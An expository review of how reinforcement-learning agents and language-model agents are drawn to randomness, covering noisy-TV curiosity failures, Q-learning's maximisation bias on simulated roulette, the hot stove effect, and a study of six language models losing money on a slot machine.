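reward = predicted old log error − present log error

If the squared error in some corridor was 0.2 before the update and is 0.1 now, the reward is ln 0.2 − ln 0.1 = 0.69. In front of a television, the error might be 0.3 before and after, so the reward is zero on average. The program measures the present error on a new observation before training on it, so memorising the last image earns no reward. The researchers prove that the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. Their proof assumes noise that follows a bell curve of constant width, and they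 acknowledge that the analysis is difficult without this assumption.

The original formula has a different limitation for language models, because it requires the model's error on something it has already seen. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* argues that a system learning in context, by reading its history without changing its parameters, cannot in general provide this quantity through its own prediction errors.

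### Subtracting the noise the model expects

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the prediction error as the reward but subtract an estimate of the noise. Their forward model has two outputs, or heads. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts σ², the variance of the observation around that prediction. In its simplest form, the quantity that training minimises is

loss = error² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

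A large σ² makes the first term smaller but the second one larger. For a given average squared error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals it, so the second head learns how wrong the first head usually is. The reward is then

reward = error² − ησ²

where η sets the strength of the correction. On the slot machine, a trained model predicts −0.10 with a variance of 1.89. With η = 1, a win earns 2.1² − 1.89 = 2.52 and a loss earns 0.9² − 1.89 = −1.08. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to zero.

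Small changes to the formula affect whether noise attracts the agent. In their grid worlds, the researchers set negative rewards to zero. On the slot machine, this would make playing attractive again, because wins would still earn 2.52 and losses would earn zero, an average of 0.76 per play. The change does less harm with images, because averaging over the many numbers in an image makes the error on a screen of static nearly constant. In video games, the researchers used η = 2 instead. Noise then earns a negative reward on average, so the agent earns more by looking at a wall it can predict perfectly.

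The game tests used Super Mario and Space Invaders with an extra action that replaced the next frame with a random picture. With this action, noise subtraction outperformed random network distillation, inverse-dynamics features and a plain pixel-prediction reward. Without it, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features did better.

A third game, Bank Heist, already contained a source of randomness that acted as a noisy television. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and the banks reappear in random places whenever the car leaves one maze and enters another. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. This happened to earn a high score, because a bank sometimes appeared on top of the car. When the researchers added noise subtraction, the agent explored more of the maze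 but scored fewer points.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation. The variance head can mistake the model's ignorance for noise, and its estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which are the ones a curious agent should visit. A blanket penalty can also keep an agent from crossing a noisy area to reach something worth learning. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) addresses this second problem with the reward

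reward = learnable uncertainty − λ ln(1 + excess noise / σ₀²)

The excess noise is the estimated noise minus a multiple of the learnable uncertainty the agent can expect to find shortly afterwards, with a minimum of zero. A noisy corridor that leads to unexplored rooms therefore carries no penalty. The penalty applies in full in a noisy dead end, though the logarithm makes it grow slowly.

### Progress and subtraction compared

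*Beyond Noisy-TVs* tests both approaches on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. An image of a 0 is always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps, and until then it gave a higher reward for the random pairs. An agent using noise subtraction would therefore have favoured noise at first.

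A second test used a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit. The agent using Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,434 places when the middle room had a wall of flickering pixels, and 1,340 when random pictures appeared whenever the agent stood idle. Without noise, a method that compares each view with a memory of earlier ones did slightly better than Learning Progress Monitoring, visiting 1,276 places. Learning Progress Monitoring visited more places with noise than without it, so differences of this size are probably due partly to chance.

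The clearest comparison comes from Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build momentum. The researchers added a control that froze the car and returned random observations. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the car reached, averaging over five runs.

| Intrinsic reward | Cells reached without noise | Cells reached with noise |
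|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several forward models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Two of the other methods explored more without noise, but adding noise reduced exploration least for Learning Progress Monitoring. Its score with noise had a standard deviation of nearly 15 percentage points, so its lead over the disagreement reward is uncertain. The disagreement reward resists noise because forward models trained on enough static all predict the same average. Noise subtraction scored low even without noise, which suggests that it suited this task badly or needed more tuning. Its further drop with noise may therefore be weak evidence of how well it filters noise.

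### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Both approaches need an estimate of how large the error is or used to be. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by changing what the agent has to predict. Its example is a bet that a hidden die will show a six. The player loses and can infer that the die showed some number from one to five. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but it follows from the rules, given that the die showed one of those numbers. A player who didn't know the rules could not have explained the loss even afterwards.

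The method imitates this with a network called the generator, which looks at the situation x, the action a and the actual outcome, and produces a summary z of what was unpredictable. A second network, the reconstructor, receives x, a and z and tries to reproduce the outcome. The reward has two terms:

reward = (1/λ) × ‖reconstruction − outcome‖² + ln [p(z | x, a) / p(z)]

The first term is the error that remains in hindsight. If it were the only term, the generator could copy the whole outcome into z, and the error would vanish everywhere, including in places the agent had never understood. The second term prevents this because it is large when z depends on the situation and the action, which means that z contains something the agent could have predicted. Another network estimates this term by learning to match each z to the situation it came from.

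At the ten-image television, z can record which image appeared. The image does not depend on what the agent saw before, so the second term stays at zero, and the reconstructor soon learns to reproduce each image from z. In a new corridor, the next view depends on the agent's position. The generator can't put that view into z without raising the second term, so the agent keeps earning a reward until the reconstructor has learned the corridor.

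Jarrett and colleagues added this hindsight method to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method based on prediction error, and tested both versions in a small maze with four markers to reach. Without noise, both reached all four. When blocks in the maze moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got past the second marker. When doing nothing covered the view with random pixels, the BYOL-Explore agent did nothing endlessly, and random network distillation also did much worse. The hindsight version explored as well as it had without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no task reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. These experiments used three runs per condition, and a wider test on ten Atari games used only one.

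The researchers also tested Bank Heist, where the hindsight version scored far more points than BYOL-Explore. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that, in the same game, the agent caught in the trap scored higher than the agent that escaped, so the score is poor evidence of exploration there. The maze markers and the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge are better evidence for the hindsight method.

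In theory, the reward falls to zero everywhere once the agent has learned enough, but only if the networks can represent how the environment works. If the reconstructor is too simple to reproduce the outcome even with the right z, the error persists and continues to attract the agent.

### Growing used to a kind of surprise

Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, start from the observation that two surprises of the same size can differ in kind. An ordinary curiosity reward uses only the length of the error, ‖prediction − observation‖. Their method keeps the whole list of differences, u, and asks whether it resembles earlier ones. A short-term memory holds the 128 most recent surprises of the current attempt and combines them into the closest match it can find for u. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, then receives u together with this match. The reward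 is the autoencoder's error:

reward = ‖reproduced surprise − actual surprise‖

The autoencoder can easily reproduce a surprise that follows a familiar pattern, so such a surprise earns little reward. White noise follows no pattern, so the method has to rely on the autoencoder learning to copy its input. But if the autoencoder copied everything perfectly, no event would earn a reward. The method therefore works only if the autoencoder gets better at copying white noise sooner than it does for rare events such as finding a key.

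The test was a maze in which the agent carried the television and could switch on white noise at any time. Random network distillation with the surprise memory reached an average task reward of 0.9, about 25% more than without the memory. An agent with no curiosity reached 0.85. Le and colleagues also measured the intrinsic reward at seven moments in an attempt, two of them in front of the television. Watching the television still earned the agent the highest intrinsic reward, although less than before.

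The results were similar in a grid world with deadly lava. On a scale where 100 is the reward for reaching the goal, the agent without curiosity averaged 78. Random network distillation lowered this to 25, because the unusual views near the lava attracted the agent, and adding the surprise memory raised it to 71. The researchers combined four curiosity rewards with the memory. Only one of these combinations beat the agent without curiosity in this task, but all four did in another grid world, which had moving obstacles.

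### Paying for changes in a potential

Potential-based shaping accepts that a reward may be drawn to the wrong things and removes the profit from staying there. The designer gives every situation s a number φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent only for the change from one situation to the next:

bonus = γφ(next) − φ(now)

where γ is the discount on future rewards. Suppose the potential is 5 in front of a television and 0 everywhere else. An agent turns to the television, watches for two more steps and looks away. The table compares an ordinary curiosity bonus of 5 for every look with the shaping bonus.

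| Step | What the agent does | Ordinary bonus | Shaping, γ = 1 | Shaping, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns to the television | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | Keeps watching | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Keeps watching | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Looks away | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Without discounting, the ordinary bonus adds up to 15 and the shaping bonus adds up to zero. With γ = 0.9, each step counts for nine tenths of the one before, so the shaping total is 4.5 − 0.45 − 0.405 − 3.645 = 0. An agent that never looked away would lose 0.5 at every further step, and these discounted losses would exactly cancel the initial 4.5. In general, the intermediate potentials cancel, and N steps leave only γᴺφ(last) − φ(first). An agent whose attempt ended in front of the television would keep part of the bonus, so designers often set the potential to zero at the final step.

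Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus of this form never changes which behaviour is best for the task. Curiosity does not fit the form directly, because how surprising a place is depends on everything the agent has seen so far. In *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), Lidayan, Dennis and Russell therefore let the potential depend on the agent's whole history. They prove that if this potential has an upper limit and never decreases, it leaves the best behaviour almost unchanged in the long run. Such a potential can rise noticeably only a limited number of times, and after that no behaviour gains much from it.

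They use this to rebuild the curiosity reward of Pathak and colleagues from two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model on the current observation, which encourages the agent to visit unfamiliar places. The other is the best accuracy the forward model has reached so far on a fixed set of test cases, which encourages the agent to improve the forward model. Watching static can't keep raising this accuracy.

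Lidayan and colleagues tried this in a row of eight positions, with the goal at one end and a television near the start. When the ordinary curiosity reward was strong enough, the agent learned to watch television and earned almost none of the task's reward. With the rebuilt reward, it found the goal sooner than an agent without curiosity. However, the test favoured the method. The researchers set the fixed model's errors by hand to 0 at the start, 1 at the next three positions and 3 beyond them, so the potential already led towards the goal.

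The theorems concern the behaviour an agent should finally settle on and don't guarantee that it will explore well while learning. In Mountain Car, a potential equal to the car's distance from the bottom of the valley neither helped nor hurt. The researchers suspect that the car lost its bonus whenever it rolled back, which it has to do to gain momentum. Using the greatest distance reached so far solved this. Shaping also needs some other reward in the environment. Without one, a potential that depends only on the agent's position gives every course of action the same total, so the agent has no lasting reason to prefer exploring.

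### Randomness and difficulty

Rewards for novelty, such as random network distillation, still fail when there is an endless supply of new images. Rewarding learning progress is safer, because the error on each new image stays about the same. But an agent rewarded this way could still get stuck watching a television that shows a new, simple pattern every hour. It would be learning, but nothing useful. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as how much it raises the reward the best possible agent could expect, and by this standard the patterns are worthless. An agent that does not yet know what its task requires can't apply that standard reliably.

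Noise can also look learnable for a while, because its statistics are learnable. If a model begins by treating a thousand images as equally likely, its surprise at each one falls from 6.9 nats to 2.3 once it learns that the television shows only ten of them. This is real learning progress, and it ends when the model knows the odds. If someone changes the set of images every evening, the model has new odds to learn the next day, and an attacker could make such changes to bring the agent back.

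The hardest cases are patterns that the model cannot learn. True randomness is unpredictable to any learner, but whether a pattern is too difficult depends on the learner's capacity, its memory and what it can observe. For example, software "random" numbers usually come from a fixed formula, so anyone who knows the formula and its starting value can predict them all. An ordinary forward model cannot tell them from noise.

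Blad and colleagues found a simple case in a chain of rooms connected by doors. The agent sees only a small area in front of it, so turning reveals things outside its previous view. An agent that remembered the layout could predict much of what it would see, because the rooms do not change. But the forward model uses only the current view, so its error on turns never disappears. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity turned more and moved forward less, and with six rooms it did barely better than an agent with no curiosity.

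One way to tell noise from a difficult pattern is to change the learner. If a larger model, a longer memory or more training lowers the error, there was a pattern to learn. If the error stays the same, there may still be a pattern that an even larger model could learn. No program can settle the question in every case, because no general procedure can decide whether a sequence has a shorter description, which is a standard result in the theory of computation.

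Curiosity rewards designed to ignore noise can make an agent leave a learnable task too early. Neural networks sometimes show no improvement for a long time and then improve abruptly. A learning-progress reward is zero throughout such a plateau, so the agent may leave before the breakthrough. Noise subtraction is worse at the breakthrough itself because it can penalize the improvement. If the squared error drops from 1.89 to 0.5 while the variance head still predicts 1.89, the reward is −1.39.

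Blad and colleagues propose detecting learning from changes in the model's parameters instead of from its errors. Training on noise pushes the parameters in varying directions that cancel out over time, while training on a learnable pattern keeps pushing them the same way. Their reward measures how strongly a new example acts on the parameters that are already changing consistently. With this reward, the agent in the six-room chain reached the goal. In a separate test with image labels, up to 75% of them random, the method chose examples almost equally often from clean and noisy groups. It therefore did not favour noise, but its model learned no faster than one trained on examples chosen at random. The method also counts memorising arbitrary facts as learning. Blad and colleagues have not yet tested it on a plateau, where the model is learning but its error stays the same.

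## Q-learning at the roulette table

An agent can overvalue gambling even if money is its only reward. The money learner in the slot-machine example had one bet to compare with walking away, and it stopped once it had learned the odds. A learner with many bets must estimate the value of the best one, and the bet with the highest estimate is often just the one that has been luckiest.

The standard learning rule for such choices is Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. When an action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the agent updates its estimate:

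Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate and γ the discount on future rewards. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions the agent could take next, so the update credits each action with the best return that appears to be available afterwards. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the agent loses $1 on a bet, but its best next action has an estimate of $2. The target for the losing bet is −1 + 0.95 × 2 = 0.90, so the update moves the bet's estimate towards a profit of $0.90.

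### The luckiest of ten bets

Imagine a casino with ten bets, each truly worth −0.05 per dollar. The agent has tried them all, and its estimates have a standard error of 0.2, which is their typical distance from the truth. No single estimate is biased. But the highest of ten independent, normally distributed estimates lies on average 1.54 standard errors above their common mean:

−0.05 + 1.54 × 0.2 ≈ +0.26

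Stopping is worth zero, so betting looks better unless all ten estimates fall below zero, and the chance of that is only 0.6%. Relying on the highest of several noisy estimates makes the agent overestimate the value of betting, an error called maximisation bias. The bias grows with the number of options. With 170 equally poor bets and the same standard error, the highest estimate averages about +0.49.

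If the agent only had to choose once, more data would solve the problem. The expected highest estimate falls to zero when the standard error is about 0.032, which takes 38 times as many observations. Q-learning makes the bias harder to remove because it writes the highest estimate back into its value table. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that inflated targets produce inflated estimates, which produce further inflated targets. In roulette this loop is as short as possible because every bet returns the agent to the same state.

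### A hundred thousand trials of roulette

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested the rule on a simulated roulette game in which the player could place any of 170 different one-dollar bets or walk away, which ended the game and paid nothing. Almost every bet lost 5.3 cents on average. The player had unlimited funds, and γ was 0.95. The correct value of a bet was about −$0.05, because the best action after it was to walk away.

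After 100,000 trials, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 when the learning rate after n updates was 1/n, which gives a plain average of the targets. With a rate of 1/n^0.8, which shrinks more slowly, the estimates were between $9.58 and $9.64. In both cases the agent overvalued all 170 bets by nearly the same amount, so a few freak results did not cause the error.

The first few trials can produce values this large. A winning bet on a single number earns $35, and with 38 numbers on the wheel, at least one such bet will probably win on the first trial. The learning rate is 1 on that trial, so the winning bet's estimate becomes $35. On the second trial, the update adds 0.95 × 35, or about $33, to every bet's target. The learning rate is now one half, so a bet that has lost both times has an estimate of nearly $16.

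The estimates then fall very slowly. When all bets stand at $22.65, the average target is −0.053 + 0.95 × 22.65 = $21.46, which is $1.19 below the estimates. But after 100,000 trials, a learning rate of 1/n moves an estimate by only a hundred-thousandth of this difference, about a thousandth of a cent per trial. Another 100,000 trials would lower the estimates by roughly 80 cents, and halving them would take about 440,000 times as many trials as the agent has had. With the slower-shrinking rate, the step at this point is ten times larger relative to the error, and another 100,000 trials would lower the estimates from $9.60 to between $6 and $7.

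Even-Dar and Mansour had already proved the general result in *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (2003). With a learning rate of 1/n, the time Q-learning needs can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the agent looks and is 20 in the roulette game. With a rate such as 1/n^0.8, the time grows only polynomially.

Designers often make an agent optimistic about actions it has rarely tried, so that it will try them. Van Hasselt distinguishes the roulette result from this kind of optimism. The initial estimate of $0 was already optimistic, since every bet loses money on average, and the agent's estimates were far higher after it had tried each bet 100,000 times.

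### Choosing with one table and valuing with another

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables, A and B, and trains them on separate experiences. To update A, the agent finds the action a* that looks best in A but takes its value from B:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α × [r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)]

Updates to B swap the roles of the two tables. In the casino with ten bets, splitting the data in half raises each table's standard error to 0.28, and the highest estimate in A averages +0.39. But the luck that raised that estimate in A has no effect on B, where the same bet averages −0.05. In the roulette experiment, double Q-learning approached the correct values much sooner than Q-learning and did not noticeably underestimate them.

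Nevertheless, this method tends to underestimate values. In the ten-bet casino, the correct value of the next situation is zero because the agent can leave, but A almost always picks a bet, and B's estimate for that bet is −0.05. Van Hasselt proves that the double estimate never exceeds the true maximum on average, and that it is too low on average whenever A sometimes picks an inferior action. The bias disappears if all actions are equally good.

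Double Q-learning can underestimate values by a large margin in other tasks. In a grid-world experiment in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022), Q-learning's average estimate was about 14.75, far too high, and double Q-learning's was about −7.58, too low. Van Hasselt's own grid world gave a random reward of −12 or +10 for each step before the goal. Double Q-learning collected much more reward there than Q-learning, although its estimate for the starting position was hardly more accurate. An agent can choose well with wrong values as long as it ranks the actions correctly. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) adds that replacing overestimation with underestimation is not always an improvement, and proposes controlling the bias by taking the minimum over an adjustable number of estimates.

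### Overestimation in deep networks

Current systems usually replace the table of action values with a neural network, as in the deep Q-network (DQN) that learned to play Atari games. Double DQN, the best-known correction for DQN's overestimation, uses the current network to choose the next action and an older copy to estimate that action's value. The economics survey reports that this reduced overestimation by a factor of three to five on 49 Atari games and raised the median score by 20%.

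However, a copy shares many of the original's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) tested Double DQN on 57 Atari games and found that it predicted higher returns than it achieved in all of them except Montezuma's Revenge. Their method trains two value functions that share most of a network, each learning from the other's estimates. It reduced overestimation in 42 games and learned better in 47, with an aggregate score 31% above Double DQN's. Two separate networks lowered the estimates further, often below the true values, but their aggregate score was only 23% above Double DQN's. Giving each separate network its own store of experience lowered the estimates again but made play substantially worse, so reducing overestimation does not necessarily improve the agent.

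Generalisation also gives networks a source of overestimation that tables lack. When a reward raises an action's value in one situation, the network tends to raise it in similar situations too. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a resulting feedback loop in which the rewarded action also becomes the highest-valued one in the next situation, and that raised value feeds back into the original estimate. In the study's measurements, the maximum showed a pronounced bias towards the previous action. This resembles a player repeating a bet because it has just paid, although here the cause is the network's generalisation.

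Many agents for continuous control, such as robot arms, use clipped double Q-learning, which takes the lower of two value estimates. *Hybrid TD3* (2026) found that this produced a small, stable underestimation, while *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that such methods still overestimate. The direction of the error may well depend on the task. Some correction seems necessary, because performance in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) dropped substantially when the researchers removed a step that discards the highest predicted values.

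### The hot stove effect

A reward learner can also err in the opposite direction and avoid good gambles. It keeps choosing an option it overestimates and so discovers the mistake, but it avoids an option it underestimates and gets no evidence to correct the estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. They offered it as an alternative to attributing caution to character.

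In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) simulated bees that learned which of two flower colours held more nectar. They evolved the bees' learning rules over 500 generations by selecting the bees that gathered the most. The surviving bees then chose between two colours with the same average amount of nectar. One always held 0.5 microlitres, and the other held 1 microlitre in half the flowers and nothing in the rest. The bees clearly preferred the constant colour, even when they came from populations that had evolved without any variable flowers. Live bumblebees showed a similar preference in an earlier experiment by Leslie Real, where about 85% of their visits went to flowers that always held 2 microlitres rather than to flowers that held 6 microlitres one time in three.

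Niv and colleagues' simulated bees were cautious only because of how they learned. Such caution is usually explained by each extra drop of nectar being worth less to the bee than the last, but these bees valued every drop equally. Their learning rate had evolved to about 0.8 because the flower colours swapped rewards during each bee's life, and a slow learner would have missed the change.

With that learning rate, a learner that starts with an estimate of 0.5 for the variable colour lowers it to 0.5 + 0.8 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.1 after one empty flower. A long run of full flowers can raise the estimate to at most 1, and a single empty one then reduces it to 0.2 or less. The constant colour stays at 0.5, so a learner that always picks the higher estimate leaves the variable colour after its first empty flower and never returns.

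If the learner picks a colour at random on one visit in ten, then after an empty flower it tries the variable colour on only 5% of visits, and half of those flowers are empty too. After a full one, it chooses the variable colour 95% of the time until the next empty flower. In the long run, 9.5% of its visits go to the variable colour. The share is the same if the full flowers hold 1.5 microlitres, which makes the variable colour 50% better on average than the constant one. More experience does not change this, because each new result almost erases the effect of earlier ones.

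A learner that averages all past results for each action eventually does better. In *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, Haupt and Narayanan (2026) studied a common algorithm of this kind, which usually picks the action with the highest average and explores at random ever more rarely. They prove that if a safe action and a risky one have the same mean, and the risky results vary symmetrically around it, the probability of choosing the safe action approaches 100%. When the risky action's average is above the safe one's, the algorithm usually chooses the risky action, and the new results soon correct its average. When the average is below, the algorithm tries the risky action only while exploring, so the average stays low for a long time. If the risky action is better, the algorithm eventually learns this, but in one simulation it still chose the inferior safe action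 more than half the time after 1,000 steps.

A large enough bonus for actions with few samples makes the algorithm indifferent to risk in the long run. Giving more weight to results from actions the algorithm was unlikely to choose has the same effect, at least with two actions and enough exploration. But when Haupt and Narayanan increased these weights to the level that makes the estimates unbiased, the algorithm preferred the risky action.

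### When variance attracts and when more data helps

Both errors begin with noisy estimates, and which one dominates depends largely on where the data come from. Van Hasselt's program updated all 171 actions on every trial, so it kept revising its estimate of a bet even after an unlucky result, and the hot stove effect could not occur. An agent that chooses its own bets tries the overvalued ones more often, which helps to correct its estimates, but the correction can be slow. In a textbook example, an agent chooses between ending the game and moving to a second situation with many actions that each lose slightly on average. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) reports that after 500 attempts, Q-learning still made the losing choice nearly twice as often as the best possible agent with the same exploration rate.

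A reward learner therefore favors high-variance options most strongly when it compares many noisy options of similar value, gives distant rewards a lot of weight, and uses its highest estimate as a target. It tends to avoid high-variance options when it has a predictable alternative, reacts strongly to recent results, and learns about an option only by choosing it.

For Q-learning with a table, more data removes the overestimate in theory if the agent keeps trying every action and its learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. If the learning rate stays constant, the estimates keep fluctuating and some bias remains. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), plain Q-learning with two or more actions needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as much data as the best possible method, or 20 times as much in the roulette game. Donghwan Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time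 Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate limits on overestimates and underestimates and finds that the guarantee for overestimates can be weaker, although individual runs may not show this difference.

More training does not help an agent that learns only from a fixed set of recorded experiences, because it cannot try other actions and find out that it overestimated them. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such an agent has to guess the value of actions missing from the record, and that its updates spread the guesses that are too high.

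An adversary could exploit either error without falsifying any rewards. A casino could keep a Q-learner playing by adding bets with the same expected loss but larger, rarer prizes, because the extra bets and the larger prizes both raise the learner's highest estimate. A competitor could keep a hot-stove learner away from a good option just by making that option's results more erratic.

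## Six language models at a slot machine

The curious agents and the Q-learners went wrong while learning from rewards. A language-model agent, meaning a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment and sees the results, is usually trained before it starts a task. When it gambles, it reads a description of the game and a record of its recent bets, then writes its next decision. Wins and losses change the text it reads but not the model.

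Lee and colleagues had six language models play the slot machine that pays three times the stake on 30% of plays. The first version of their paper, from 2025, compared four models, and most news coverage relied on it. A November 2026 revision for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS supersedes it. The revision compares six models and adds other games and many controls, several of which change what the original result seems to mean.

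### The game and its prompts

Four of the models are commercial: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5-Flash from Google and Claude-3.5-Haiku from Anthropic. The other two, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, have public weights, so the researchers could also examine their internal states during play.

Each game began with $100. The prompt told the model that it was playing a slot machine at a casino, listed its balance and past results, and mentioned any losing streak. The model could then bet or stop. Under fixed betting, every bet was $10. Under variable betting, the model could choose any stake from $5 up to its whole balance. Bets lost money on average, so the stake with the highest expected value was always zero.

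The researchers tested this prompt with every combination of five short optional modules, making 32 prompts. The goal module was an instruction to set a target amount and decide accordingly, the reward module was an instruction to maximise reward, and the pattern module was a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern. The last two modules gave the payout and the win rate, which the plain prompt leaves out. Each model played 50 games per prompt under each of two betting conditions, for a total of 3,200 games.

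### Bankruptcy under fixed and variable betting

The table gives averages over 1,600 games in each condition.

| Model | Bankruptcy rate, fixed | Bankruptcy rate, variable | Average stake, variable | Rounds per game, variable | Total staked per game, variable | Average loss per game, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $23.50 | 5.5 | $128 | $11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $10.80 | 7.6 | $82 | $7 |
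| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 | 3.9 | $177 | $27 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $17.60 | 27.5 | $483 | $52 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 | 28.5 | $570 | $60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | $23.80 | 7.7 | $182 | $17 |

Bankruptcy rates under fixed betting were low partly because games tended to be too short for a player to lose everything. A player who starts with $100 and bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to go bankrupt, but the average game under fixed betting lasted between 1.8 rounds (GPT-4o-mini) and 9.0 rounds (LLaMA), depending on the model. For a fair comparison, bankruptcy has to be a realistic possibility in both conditions, as it is in several of the later controls.

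Most of the models lost about what the odds predict. LLaMA staked $570 per game and lost $60, and Claude staked $483 and lost $52, both close to the machine's expected loss of 10%. Every bet on this machine has the same expected loss per dollar, so the models' mistake was betting too much in total before they stopped.

The models also went bankrupt in different ways. Claude and LLaMA made modest bets for nearly 30 rounds. Gemini played only about four rounds, and 320 of its 769 bankruptcies came on the first bet, which must have been for nearly the whole $100. Since such a bet loses 70% of the time, Gemini probably opened this way in about 460 games, more than a quarter of the total. Loss chasing cannot explain the 320 first-bet bankruptcies, because Gemini had not yet lost a bet in those games.

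### Measuring loss chasing

Lee and colleagues describe betting with three indicators, all based on the bet-to-balance ratio, which is the stake divided by the money the player has left. Betting aggression is the average of this ratio over a game. Extreme betting is the share of bets that risk at least half the balance. Loss chasing is the relative rise in the ratio from a losing bet to the next one:

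loss chasing = (ratio of next bet − ratio of losing bet) / ratio of losing bet

Extreme bets were 19.5 percentage points more common under variable betting than under fixed betting. The loss-chasing measure is the rise in the ratio of bet to balance after a loss, which averaged 58% under variable betting. This ratio rises after a loss even if the bet stays the same. For a player who always bets $10, losing the first bet reduces the balance from $100 to $90 and raises the ratio from 0.100 to 0.111, an increase of 11%. Under fixed betting, where the model could not change its bet, the average rise was about 10%.

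Even this baseline is probably too low. A player who repeats a stake s after losing it from a balance B raises the ratio by s / (B − s), so larger stakes produce larger automatic increases. The six models' average stake under variable betting was about $23. Someone who bets $23 from $100, loses, and bets $23 again raises the ratio by 30% without raising the stake. The remaining difference still suggests that the models escalated, but by less than the headline figure.

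The 2025 version scored loss chasing by whether the dollar stake went up, and its results point the same way. The four commercial models raised their stakes after only 7–10% of losing streaks, compared with 14.5% after a single win and 22% after five wins in a row. Overall, they chased wins more than losses, although this varied from model to model. Much of what the newer indicator counts as loss chasing may therefore be a failure to cut the stake as the money runs out. This raises the share of money at risk, but it is a milder fault than doubling the stake to win back losses. In LLaMA's games, that share also tended to climb from round to round, much more steadily under variable betting than under fixed betting.

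### Larger stakes or another chance to choose

Variable betting lets a model stake more than $10, choose how much, and change the amount every round. Lee and colleagues first removed the difference in maximum stakes by setting the fixed stake in each comparison to the most that the model could bet under variable betting. The table shows bankruptcy rates under fixed and then variable betting for three models, with all five modules in the prompt and 50 games per condition.

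| Model | $10 maximum | $30 maximum | $50 maximum | $70 maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% → 2% | 0% → 20% | 4% → 26% | 0% → 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% → 12% | 2% → 40% | 30% → 56% | 2% → 56% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% → 16% | 12% → 66% | 66% → 84% | 20% → 62% |

Variable betting led to more bankruptcies in all twelve comparisons, although the models staked less per bet than under fixed betting. For two of the models, the difference at the $10 maximum is small enough to be due to chance.

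With a fixed stake of $70, GPT-4o-mini bet in only 36% of games and GPT-4.1-mini in 64%, but both bet in every game when they could choose the stake. A model that never bets cannot go bankrupt, so part of the gap in bankruptcy rates for these two models comes from their sensibly declining large fixed bets.

Gemini's results don't have this problem, because it played all 50 games in both conditions at the $70 maximum. Its average bet fell from $64.50 to $47.90 when it could choose the amount, but it played twice as many rounds and staked $282 per game instead of $188. The researchers therefore also compared bankruptcies at equal amounts staked. By the time Gemini had staked $100, it had gone bankrupt in 12% of games under fixed betting and 26% under variable betting. Bankruptcy was more common under variable betting in all 24 comparisons, which covered four combinations of model and prompt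 at six amounts. The individual differences at $100 are small enough to be due to chance, but some at higher amounts are not. By the time GPT-4.1-mini had staked $300, it had gone bankrupt in 3% of games under fixed betting and 36% under variable betting. The agreement across all 24 comparisons is weaker evidence than it seems, because they count the same games at several amounts and the researchers picked the amounts after the games had finished.

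A test on LLaMA separates the freedoms more cleanly. Each condition in the table adds one freedom to the condition above it.

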